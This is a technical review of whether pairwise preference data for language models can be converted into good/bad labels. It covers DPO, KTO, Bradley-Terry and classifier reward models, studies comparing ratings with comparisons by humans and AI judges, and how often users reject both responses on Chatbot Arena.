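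The guarantee is only as useful as the DPO loss. Zhang and Ranganath show that a model's DPO loss can improve while its win rate gets worse. This can happen when training improves the model's ranking of the dataset's responses but also shifts probability toward bad responses outside the dataset.

### What a classifier learns from wins and losses

The case is stronger for reward models because many of their uses require only a ranking. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Doubling every reward, or applying any other strictly increasing function, leaves the choice unchanged. Sun and colleagues call the property that matters order consistency, meaning that whenever one response is truly better than another, the reward model scores it higher.

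Nobody observes the true order, so Sun and colleagues work with judges who make mistakes. They assume that a judge's chance of picking the better response increases with the quality gap, from 50% toward 100%. They prove that a model which agrees closely enough with reliable enough judges will mostly get the true order right. If judges are right at least 97.4% of the time and the model disagrees with them on 0.5% of comparisons, the theorem guarantees only 70% correct orderings. A simpler argument gives about 97%, since the model can be wrong only where it disagrees with the judge or where the judge is wrong. Neither argument covers very noisy data, because no model can match a judge's random mistakes 99.5% of the time.

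A Bradley-Terry reward model enforces the order by construction, since it predicts from the difference between two scores. Sun and colleagues ask whether an ordinary classifier could learn it instead, with winners labelled 1, losers labelled 0 and no record of which response met which. Their justification is a union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of two errors is no more than the sum of their chances. If the classifier correctly identifies the winner as a winner and the loser as a loser, it has the pair in the right order. A misordered pair therefore needs at least one mistake:

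$$P(\text{pair in the wrong order}) \le P(\text{winner misclassified}) + P(\text{loser misclassified})$$

A classifier that misclassifies 10% of winners and 15% of losers gets at most 25% of pairs in the wrong order. The true figure may be much lower. If both responses in a pair are excellent and the classifier scores the winner 0.9 and the loser 0.8, it has misclassified the loser but ranked the pair correctly.

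The classifier's output also has a clear meaning, which isn't the one that the words "good" and "bad" suggest. Cross-entropy training brings the output close to the share of 1s among similar responses, which is the chance that such a response wins its comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for response $i$ and a random opponent $j$, this is

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \mathbb{E}_j\big[\sigma(r_i - r_j)\big]$$

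A response's chance of winning against a fixed pool of opponents increases with $r_i$. So if all the responses to a prompt face the same pool, and the classifier estimates their chances accurately, it ranks them correctly. This is the best theoretical argument for the conversion, and it holds even if none of the responses is acceptable. Sun and colleagues also prove that the log-odds of winning are at least $r_i - C$, where $C$ is the logarithm of the opponents' average $e^{r_j}$. $C$ is the same for every response that faces the same pool, but it changes when the pool does.

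### How the classifiers performed

Sun and colleagues tested this in more than 12,000 runs. They used six base models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets, each of which has about 42,000 training prompts and 2,300 test prompts. Every base model wrote 10 responses per training prompt and 500 per test prompt. Existing open reward models, which the researchers called golden reward models, supplied the "true" quality of each response in place of human judges.

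They trained three kinds of reward model on the simulated comparisons: a small Bradley-Terry neural network, a classifier with the same network design, and a classifier built with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. To score each reward model, they used it to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt and measured how much the golden reward improved over the base model.

Across both datasets, the classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and colleagues then varied the judges' reliability over six settings, so that between 5% and 38% of the preferences in sets of 40,000 comparisons were wrong. As errors increased, the classifiers' performance fell less than the Bradley-Terry model's, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the preferences were wrong. In a separate test with 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons at a fixed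 level of reliability, the classifiers remained better and improved more consistently as data was added.

One possible explanation is that a Bradley-Terry model estimates the probability of each preference as well as its direction, which Sun and colleagues describe as a potentially harder problem. With clean data, the extra information about which items were compared seems worth using. They also ran every method with a single default configuration, so tuning might remove some of the difference.

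The same experiments tested cross-prompt comparisons, in which the golden reward model compared responses to different prompts, chosen at random. Sun and colleagues expected this to help because it widens the gaps in quality, so a judge makes fewer mistakes. In their model of judging, a judge gets 67.5% of same-prompt comparisons right at a baseline variance in quality and 84.3% when the variance is ten times as large.

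Cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons. The gain was largest when the same-prompt pairs were the two middle-ranked responses out of 10, and it mostly vanished when they were the best and the worst. The average gap between responses in randomly drawn pairs was close to the gap in the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary preference data probably contains many near-ties.

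Drawing random opponents from across prompts may also help classifiers, because every response then faces the same pool. In the two-prompt example, when judges compare within prompts, the 6 always faces an 8 and the 4 always faces a 2. If each response instead meets the other three equally often, the 6 wins about 66% of the time and the 4 about 34%, which puts them in the right order.

These results support the conversion for ranking, but the conditions were favourable. Each simulated judge had one consistent scale of quality and made mistakes that depended only on the gap in quality between the two responses. Both responses to a prompt came from the same base model, so in the random same-prompt pairs, neither had systematically weaker rivals. Best-of-500 tests the order of responses to one prompt, not whether the chosen response is acceptable. Sun and colleagues also didn't train a language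 model directly on the labels, as KTO does.

### Noisy and contradictory preferences

KTO's theory starts from the fact that human preferences are noisy. Ethayarajh and colleagues show in Proposition 4.1 that a row's influence on training approaches zero as its log-ratio moves far from $z_0$ in either direction, provided the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. This follows from the factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which becomes tiny at both ends of the S-curve.

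DPO and KTO weight difficult data differently. If the model ranks a pair in the wrong order by four units of $\beta r_\theta$, DPO gives the pair nearly twice the weight it had at the start of training. KTO gives a desirable row four units below $z_0$ about 7% of its starting weight. This low weight helps if the row was mislabelled. For example, if a careless click made a harmful answer the winner, the row would have little effect under KTO once the model had learned to avoid such answers.

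Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary. For instance, training might reduce the probability of an unusual correct answer because it resembles many bad ones, and the answer's "good" label would then have the least effect on training when it was needed. They suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to reduce this underfitting.

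It's also not obvious that the proposition helps with the conversion's typical errors. KTO ignores no examples at the first training step. When both responses in a pair are good, the loser is wrongly labeled bad, but it is an ordinary response with an ordinary log-ratio, so its label can affect training at full strength. The protection applies to labels that conflict with what the model has already learned, whether or not those labels are wrong.

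Theorem 4.3 deals with judges who contradict one another. Suppose a share $p$ of them, more than half, prefer $y_a$ to $y_b$, and the rest prefer $y_b$. After the conversion, $y_a$ has good and bad labels in the ratio $p$ to $1-p$, and $y_b$ has the reverse. With equal weights of 1, the KTO loss becomes

$$1 - (2p-1)\big[\sigma(u_a) - \sigma(u_b)\big]$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the two responses' values of $\beta(r_\theta - z_0)$. The contradictory labels partly cancel, and what is left favours the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update raises the probability of $y_a$ relative to $y_b$, if these are the only two responses and $z_0$ stays fixed during the update. The equal weights matter. With a 60% majority and $\lambda_D$ twice $\lambda_U$, the loss falls when either response's score goes up.

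The theorem contrasts this with DPO, whose best possible model may still give the minority's choice a higher probability. DPO's optimum satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_a \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_b \mid x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a 60% majority, the first factor is about 58, so $y_b$ stays ahead only if the reference model favoured it by more than 58 to 1. With a 51% majority, $y_b$ stays ahead if the reference model favoured it by more than about 1.5 to 1. The comparison is a little unfair to DPO because it compares the direction of a KTO update with DPO's final result. DPO also moves toward the majority's choice from its starting point, but the drift penalty makes it stop early.

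KTO's lack of a stopping point is a weakness if the goal is a full ranking. If each score can move freely and $z_0$ is fixed, KTO would raise the scores of a response that wins 60% of its comparisons and one that wins 90% without limit, only at different speeds. Cross-entropy would settle at a different score for each. The argument that a classifier recovers the ranking therefore applies more directly to BCO's cross-entropy loss than to KTO's loss.

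Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that DPO should work better when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO when they contain a lot of both. Sun and colleagues similarly found that the Bradley-Terry model performs better when errors are rare, though the two groups trained different kinds of model.

### When responses face different rivals

All of this relies on a response's chance of winning, which depends on its opponents. The table shows how often a response worth 4 and a response worth 6 would win against three pools of opponents under the Bradley-Terry model. As before, a response is good if it is worth more than 5.

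| Rivals, in equal numbers | Response worth 4 wins | Response worth 6 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 and 2 | 93% | 99% |
| Worth 2 and 8 | 45% | 55% |
| Worth 8 and 10 | 1% | 7% |

The better response wins more often in every row, so a classifier trained on any one pool would rank the two correctly. But if the 4 were compared only with the weakest rivals and the 6 only with the strongest, the 4 would win 93% of the time and the 6 would win 7%. A classifier that learned those rates would rank the unacceptable response far above the acceptable one, even if both answered the same prompt and no judge made an unusual mistake. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the intact pairs could avoid this error if some comparisons connected the two groups of rivals.

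Datasets that mix responses from several models could easily create such mismatches. If the builders usually pair a mediocre model with a weak one and a better model with the strongest one, the mediocre model's responses will get "good" labels and the better model's will get "bad" ones. Randomly pairing the responses to each prompt would prevent this.

Win rates are still a sensible target if the opponent is specified. Zhang and Ranganath argue that they are the only evaluation of a language model that preference data supports without further assumptions. They require the score to rise when judges become more likely to prefer the model's response, and to weight prompts, responses and opponents by how often they occur. The only scores that meet both requirements are win rates against a chosen opponent and variants that first apply an increasing function to each preference probability.

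They also prove that under the Bradley-Terry model, the same language model is optimal against every opponent. Without that assumption, the optimal model can depend on the opponent. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then A is the best choice against B, and C is the best choice against A. The naive conversion would label each of the three good or bad depending on which answer it was compared with.

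Recentring the scores doesn't turn a win rate into a measure of acceptability either. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a penalty that keeps the rewards in each training batch summing to about zero, to stop reward models from producing extreme values. This gives the scale a zero point, but its position depends on which responses are in the batch. Even in a batch of excellent responses, some would have to score below zero.

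## Studies that collect ratings and comparisons of the same responses

If people judge as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, ratings of single responses should rank them in much the same order as comparisons between them. Several research groups have tested this by collecting both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. The two rankings often differ, partly because people are inconsistent whichever method they use and partly because seeing a second response changes what they notice.

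### Two methods, two verdicts

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is an early study of this kind. It used about 5,200 instructions, with five responses to each from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Judges either rated a single response from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, or saw two responses and picked the better one or called them equal. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000 pairs both ways. Crowdworkers did the same for 500 pairs, with 13 people giving the ratings and 13 others making the comparisons.

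Bansal and colleagues then turned the ratings into comparisons. A 5 against a 4 became a preference for the first response, and equal ratings became a tie. These derived comparisons disagreed with the direct ones on 59% of pairs for the humans and 58% for the AI judge. The human results break down like this, as shares of all pairs:

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 better | Comparison: response 2 better |
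|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs. In another 27.5%, the ratings tied but the comparison produced a winner, and in 17.5% the comparison tied but the ratings produced a winner. So in about three quarters of the disagreements, one method gave a tie and the other a preference. For the AI judge, the methods picked opposite winners in 8.9% of pairs, and only one of them gave a tie in 49.1%.

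The comparison prompt told the AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to name one of the two responses, so it couldn't answer "equal". Bansal and colleagues ran each comparison twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie when the judge's choice changed. In the 47% of comparisons recorded as ties, the verdict therefore depended on which response came first.

Much of the human disagreement would probably have appeared even if everyone had used the same method. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Applying the same scoring to the table gives 63.1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the table compares two panels of three, and panels should agree more than individuals do. But switching from ratings to comparisons clearly can't account for all of the headline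 60% disagreement.

The two methods disagreed more often on pairs with close ratings. Among pairs where both methods produced a winner, the average difference in human ratings was 1.58 points when the methods agreed and 1.28 when they disagreed.

The written explanations suggest that the judges also paid attention to different things. One instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither response followed it. The first was a question about which of two people was better at peeling oranges, and the second was a long story that then gave away its own answer. Two of the three people who compared them chose the second, one of whom called the first "kind of boring in comparison", so the naive conversion would label the second response good. The people who rated the responses separately gave the first 4, 4 and 5, and the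 second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the second broke so many of the instructions.

### Each method favours the model trained on it

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on the AI judge's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. Judges then compared the selected responses with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

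When humans judged by comparison, a random Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. The ratings-trained reward model raised this to 39.2%, and the comparison-trained one to 45.1%. When humans judged by rating, the ratings-trained model did slightly better, gaining 5 points against 4.3 for the comparison-trained one. Almost all the human evidence that reward models do better when judged by the type of feedback they were trained on therefore comes from the comparisons.

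The AI judge's results show a clearer crossover. In a repeat with a smaller reward model, RoBERTa-Large, the version trained on ratings had the higher win rate under rating (47.7% vs. 42.0%), while the version trained on comparisons had the higher win rate under comparison (47.3% vs. 43.9%).

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the pattern came from the two reward models' different loss functions by converting the ratings into pairs and training on them with the comparison loss. The resulting model still did better than the one trained on direct comparisons when evaluated by ratings (46% against 42%) and worse when evaluated by comparisons (45% against 47.3%), so the difference must lie in the judgements. After conversion, 57.4% of the AI judge's pairs had equal ratings and could not be used for training on preferences.

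A developer who evaluates a model with only one of these methods could thus mistake the model's agreement with that method for quality. The risk is highest when the same AI judge provides both the training data and the evaluation, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did here.

### When the same people rate and compare

Ratings and comparisons agree much more closely in a dataset from Nvidia. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) showed annotators a prompt with two responses. The annotators rated each response on five qualities, including helpfulness, on a five-point scale. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid.

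The correlation between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90. The study's design raised this number. The same people gave both judgements, one straight after the other, and could see both responses while they rated. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely. Before this cleaning, annotators agreed moderately on preferences (a weighted kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Dropping the outliers raised the kappa to 0.84.

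Even so, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons capture finer distinctions than a five-point scale. Some of these distinctions may be very small, since the guidelines told annotators to choose the shorter response if they considered the two otherwise tied.

The guidelines also show that a preference, even with a strength rating, is weak evidence of whether either response is acceptable. Annotators were to choose "better", the middle level, when one response was clearly superior but the other was still appropriate. They were to choose the same level when the superior response followed only some of the instructions and the other followed none. A "better" rating can therefore mean that both responses are acceptable, or that even the preferred one may well not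 be.

Wang and colleagues used matched data to compare reward models trained on ratings with reward models trained on preferences, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model is correct when it scores the better response higher.

| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
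| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, plain Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, loss scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |
| Ratings first, then preferences derived from ratings | 92.9 |

The scaled loss multiplies the plain Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strong the preference was. It nearly closes the gap between the plain Bradley-Terry model and the ratings model, so most of that gap seems to come from discarding the strength of the preference. The extrapolation in the fifth row moves the model's weights further in the same direction as the preference training did.

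These differences are small, and Wang and colleagues chose the saved version of each model with the best RewardBench score, so a gap of half a point may not mean much. RewardBench also tests only whether a model ranks two responses correctly, not whether it can identify acceptable ones, which is where ratings should have an advantage. The ratings model's outputs mostly stayed between 0 and 4, and each level had a stated meaning, such as "mostly helpful" for 3. The best preference model's outputs ran from about −33 to 3, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse one.

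The last row of the table is the most relevant to conversion. Preferences derived from the ratings added nothing to a model that had already learned from the ratings, whereas directly collected preferences improved it by 0.7 points. This happened even though converting ratings to preferences should be easier than the reverse, because it requires no guess about an acceptability threshold.

The contrast was larger when Wang and colleagues trained language models with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to a fixed baseline model's, the starting model scored 38.1. Training on direct preferences raised this to 40.4, and training on derived ones lowered it to 32.6. On Arena Hard, a similar test with harder prompts, both trained models scored lower than the starting model, which scored 55.7. The model trained on direct preferences scored 52.8, and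 the one trained on derived preferences scored 47.7. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, there was almost no difference between the two trained models.

### Coarse scales and private standards

A scale with few points forces ties between responses that a careful reader could tell apart. Adding points removes ties, but doesn't always rank the better response higher. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 AI judges to rate the two responses to each of 5,000 prompts separately, then compared the resulting order with GPT-4's preferences. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judge Llama 70B put 50.1% of pairs in the same order as GPT-4, tied 42.5% and reversed 7.4%. On a scale of 1 to 10, the figures were 61.2%, 27.1% and 11.7%, so the finer scale added more than twice as many agreements with GPT-4 as reversals.

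The extra points on the rating scale did not help a weaker judge, InternLM2.5 20B. Its ties fell from 69% to 34% of pairs, but correct orderings and reversals each rose by about 17 or 18 percentage points, as they would have if the ties had been broken at random.

Raters also use the same scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a 2026 study of aesthetic judgement, annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each annotator's scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. If a developer labelled everything above 3 as good, the label would depend heavily on who did the rating. Comparisons avoid this problem because a strict judge is strict with both items. In the same study, each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when it came from comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 when it came from ratings.

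Personal habits affect comparisons too. Some of the annotators never declared a tie, while others declared one in up to a quarter of comparisons. Those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group.

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that keeping only the order of each rater's scores discards usable information, even when nothing is known about how each rater uses the scale. Suppose two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. The lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. The better paper gets the higher score if the lenient reviewer scores it (0.9 against 0.1), but the lower score if the strict reviewer does (0.3 against 0.7).

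Always trusting the higher score is therefore right half the time, no better than guessing. But the gap is 0.8 when the scores are right and 0.4 when they mislead. Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scored paper with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(|y_1 - y_2|)}{2}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the scores and $w$ is any increasing function from 0 up to 1, such as $w(t) = t/(1+t)$. With that choice, the rule is right 72% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second, for an average of 54%. The trick works for any two reviewers whose scores rise with quality, because whenever one assignment gives a misleading gap, the other gives a larger gap in the right direction.

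The gain is small, and the basic proof assumes that each reviewer's scores match the ranking they would have given if asked. Wang and Shah expect this to hold for careful work such as peer review, but think it may fail for quick online tasks, which researchers use to collect much preference data.

### What a second response brings into view

Some qualities are hard to judge without something to compare them with. Christopher Hsee showed this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. Among people who saw only one, the average offer was $20 for the larger dictionary and $24 for the smaller one.

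Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so those who saw only one book relied on its cover. Those who saw both could compare the number of entries, which mattered more to them than the tear. Hsee used the term "evaluability" for this difference in how easily attributes can be judged on their own. The order could reverse without anyone being careless or inconsistent.

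A reader can tell that a language model's response is rude or ignores the requested format without seeing another response. Some other flaws are easier to notice by comparison, such as a missing exception to a legal rule, which a reader may overlook until a second answer mentions it. Chatbot users usually see one answer at a time, so separate ratings resemble ordinary use more closely than comparisons do, but an omission can still do harm when the user doesn't notice it.

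In a test close to Hsee's, Bansal and colleagues collected ratings of two responses shown side by side, on the same scale of 1 to 7, and compared the resulting order with the one from their separate ratings. The two orders disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as ratings and comparisons had. This suggests that the presence of a second response matters as well as the form of the question. Some of the disagreement must be noise, but Bansal and colleagues don't report how often two rounds of separate ratings would have disagreed, which would help show how much.

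*SAM Audio* (2025), a technical report on an audio model, gives more direct evidence that side-by-side ratings aren't absolute. Evaluators gave an output a lower score when a better one appeared next to it. Asking them to state a preference as well widened the difference between the two scores by about 0.15 points per item. But side-by-side rating also reduced the uncertainty about differences between models by up to about 20% compared with rating one output at a time. The report therefore recommends relying more on win rates and score differences than on average scores.

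The same effect may occur in HelpSteer2-Preference, because its annotators rated each response while seeing the other. An adequate answer may have scored 2 next to an excellent one and 3 next to a poor one. If so, the ratings were already partly comparisons, which would help explain the correlation of 0.90.

### Comparing directly beats comparing scores

Scores can be sorted to produce comparisons, and under the data processing inequality, a rule in information theory, manipulating data cannot add information to it. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, point out that this guarantees ratings are at least as informative as comparisons only if people compare items by first scoring each one in their heads. They tested this in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. Some people gave a number for each item, and the others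 picked the larger of two. Shah and colleagues then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

| Task | Errors, direct comparison | Errors, comparison from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |
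| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |

Direct comparison had fewer errors in every task and was always faster. The relevance and tagline tasks had no correct answers, so "errors" there means disagreements between people. Those two tasks are the most like judging a chatbot's response, and direct comparison's advantage in them was fairly small. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later paper by the same group, describes the mistaken assumption as one about noise, because converting scores into comparisons is harmless only if both kinds of judgement fluctuate in the same way.

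A single comparison still says less than an accurate score. Shah and colleagues worked out when the lower noise makes up for this. Suppose people make $n$ judgements of $d$ items. If they give scores with noise of standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the best achievable squared error per item is $d\sigma_c^2/n$. If they make comparisons with noise $\sigma_o$, the error is at most

$$\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\cdot\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right]$$

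where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $B$ is the largest score that an item can have. Both errors shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so collecting more data doesn't change which method is better. The noise in each judgement does. The factor $\kappa$ becomes tiny when items are very far apart relative to the noise, because the better one then wins almost every time and the results reveal little about how much better it is.

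This test of ratings against comparisons covers only relative scores. Comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the scale, however low the noise, so Shah and colleagues require the comparison scores to sum to zero.

In most newer human studies, comparisons are more consistent than ratings. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found higher agreement between annotators when they compared captions than when they rated them, though the ranges overlapped substantially. For captions of the same image, agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.8 to 1.0 for comparisons and from 0.7 to 1.0 for ratings.

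In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers to each task, following instructions to make one excellent, one good and one intermediate. For each task, a lawyer either scored the three answers against a detailed rubric or compared them in pairs. The answer meant to be better came out ahead 66.9% of the time in the comparisons and 54.2% of the time in the rubric scores, with ties counted as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

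When Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgements for each task, the difference became much larger. The rank correlation with the intended order averaged 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. With only three levels to rank, a modest advantage per judgement can produce a large difference in the pooled correlation.

But the better answers also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote some of the weaker answers to reverse which one was longer and asked lawyers to compare again. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share from the overall result would leave the comparisons at roughly 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%, though length may have helped the rubric scores too. Longer legal answers can be better because they cover more exceptions, so the association with length isn't necessarily a bias. Better-chosen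 criteria might also have helped the rubrics separate better answers from worse ones, which received the same number of points on about three quarters of the individual criteria in these rubrics.

### AI judges, one response at a time or two

AI models now do a lot of this judging, and style can sway them more when they compare responses than when they score each one separately. The human studies mostly didn't test for this. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two responses an AI judge preferred, then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. When comparing the two responses, the judges switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the order flipped in only 9%. The four judges were open models from the Llama and Qwen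 families, and the large ones were about as easy to sway as the small ones.

Tripathi and colleagues provide some evidence that separate scores can look stable without being too coarse to detect differences between responses. They wrote prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, along with responses that followed the rules and responses that broke one, two or three of them. Separate scores identified the response that followed the rules, whether or not the other one sounded assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate when an assertive response broke one or two rules.

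The judges also evaluated pairs in which both responses followed every rule and differed only in style. When they scored the responses separately, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of these pairs. When they compared the responses directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt offered that option. The naive conversion would label one response good and the other bad in nearly all of these pairs, on the basis of style.

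Formatting rules suit separate scoring because a judge can check them without seeing another response. Open-ended quality is harder to score this way. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge score the same response ten times, with some randomness in its answers. The most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and some did so only 40% to 50% of the time. Scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Two of the stronger judges gave the dispreferred responses an average of between 7 and 8 out of 10, so a cut-off in the middle of the scale would have labelled most of them good.

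Part of this problem comes from how developers read the scores. A judge that gives similar probabilities to 7 and 8 outputs only one of them, which discards the information in those probabilities. Girrbach and colleagues instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. This removes the randomness and nearly all the ties. It ordered pairs correctly at least as often as ordinary scores did, with gains of up to 5 percentage points, but it doesn't correct a judge's tendency to score too generously.

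Yang and colleagues also tested eight AI judges on the legal tasks. Like the lawyers, all eight recovered the intended order more often by comparing answers than by applying the rubric. This doesn't contradict Tripathi and colleagues' results, because the better legal answers were usually longer. A judge that gives too much credit for thoroughness would do well on the legal test and badly on Tripathi and colleagues' test.

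Comparisons by AI judges can also fail to form a consistent order. With Llama 3 models as judges, Tripathi and colleagues found that 7.6% to 10.8% of samples violated transitivity, meaning the judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Scoring each response separately avoids this problem because numbers always have an order.

### What the labels inherit

The human data from Bansal and colleagues allows a rough comparison between ratings and the naive conversion, which labels the winner of each pair good and the loser bad. Annotators who compared responses chose a winner in 69% of pairs. Among those pairs, the separate ratings were higher for the winner in 40%, tied in 40% and higher for the loser in 21%. Applying a single threshold to the ratings would give tied responses the same label, and could never label a lower-rated winner good and its loser bad. The converted labels could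 therefore match the rating-based labels for both responses in at most 40% of these pairs, and only where the threshold fell between the two scores.

Both ratings and comparisons can produce misleading labels. A response may be rated "bad" because the rater is strict, or "good" because an AI judge likes nearly everything. In a comparison, a response may be labeled "bad" because it is slightly duller in tone, shorter or, with AI judges, shown in an unfavorable position. Averaging over many judges reduces random mistakes under either method, but doesn't remove a bias that the judges share.

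Most of these studies have no independent measure of quality, so they can't settle which method is right. The others use a simpler measure, such as the area of a circle or a formatting rule. The studies do show that ratings and comparisons partly measure different things. Converting ratings into pairs misses preferences that people express when asked to choose. Labeling the preferred response in a pair good and the other bad produces judgments that people often don't make when they see one response alone.

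## How often both responses are bad, or both are good

The share of wrong labels depends on how often the responses in a pair are both good or both bad, and that depends on how "bad" is defined. It could mean that a user finds the response unacceptable, that the response falls below a written standard such as a safety rule or a minimum score, or that it is worse than what the model being trained already writes. An old chatbot's answer to a simple history question could satisfy the user and break no rule, yet be a poor example for a much stronger model. Users might therefore reject both responses in a sixth of pairs, while a much larger share of the preferred responses are worse than what the model in training writes.

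### Responses that users reject

The largest source of evidence about users is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, then Arena). A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes that the left is better, the right is better, it's a tie, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.8 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters chose "both are bad" 17.0% of the time and "tie" 18.7%, so about 64% of votes had a winner.

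If the site had forced every voter to pick a winner, the naive conversion would have labelled one response good in each of the rejected pairs. About 17% of the "good" labels would then have been false by the voter's own standard. This assumes, as Chen and colleagues do in their model, that voters reject both answers exactly when even the better one falls below a personal threshold of acceptability. Some voters probably pick the less bad answer instead, which would make 17% too low. Others may reject both out of irritation with an answer they could have used.

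Voting habits also differ with experience. For the same pair of models in the same month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that voting is voluntary, so the data depend on who uses the site and who votes. A user who gets two useless answers may leave without voting.

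The rates vary with the task and the models. In *WebDev Arena*, a version of the site where models build small web applications, users rejected both results in 18% of votes and called a tie in 7.8%. LMArena's *WebDev Arena* reports that ties and rejections of both responses each made up 16% of votes on the main site. LMArena attributes many of the web rejections to code that didn't compile or relied on nonexistent libraries. Users can see immediately that an application doesn't run, but they may not notice a wrong date in an essay. Many WebDev votes came from the sample prompts on the site's front page, and removing duplicates cut the data from 103,096 votes to 61,473.

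*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports that users comparing chatbots that search the web rejected both answers in 11.4% of 5,103 single-question comparisons and called a tie in another 20.5%. Peter Gostev of Arena gave more recent figures in a talk published by AI Engineer, *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026). He counted only comparisons between the top 25 models, so that pairs of weak models wouldn't dominate the results.

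| Votes | Share "both are bad" | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All Chatbot Arena votes, 2023–24 | 17.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| Two models with downloadable weights | 23.2% | Chen and colleagues |
| Two fixed versions of OpenAI or Anthropic models | 13.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| Easy English prompts, one question only | 14.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Prompts that many users repeated | 11.1% | Chen and colleagues |
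| Questions for chatbots with web search | 11.4% | *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* |
| Web applications | 18% | LMArena |
| Expert software tasks, top 25 models, spring 2024 | 23.5% | AI Engineer |
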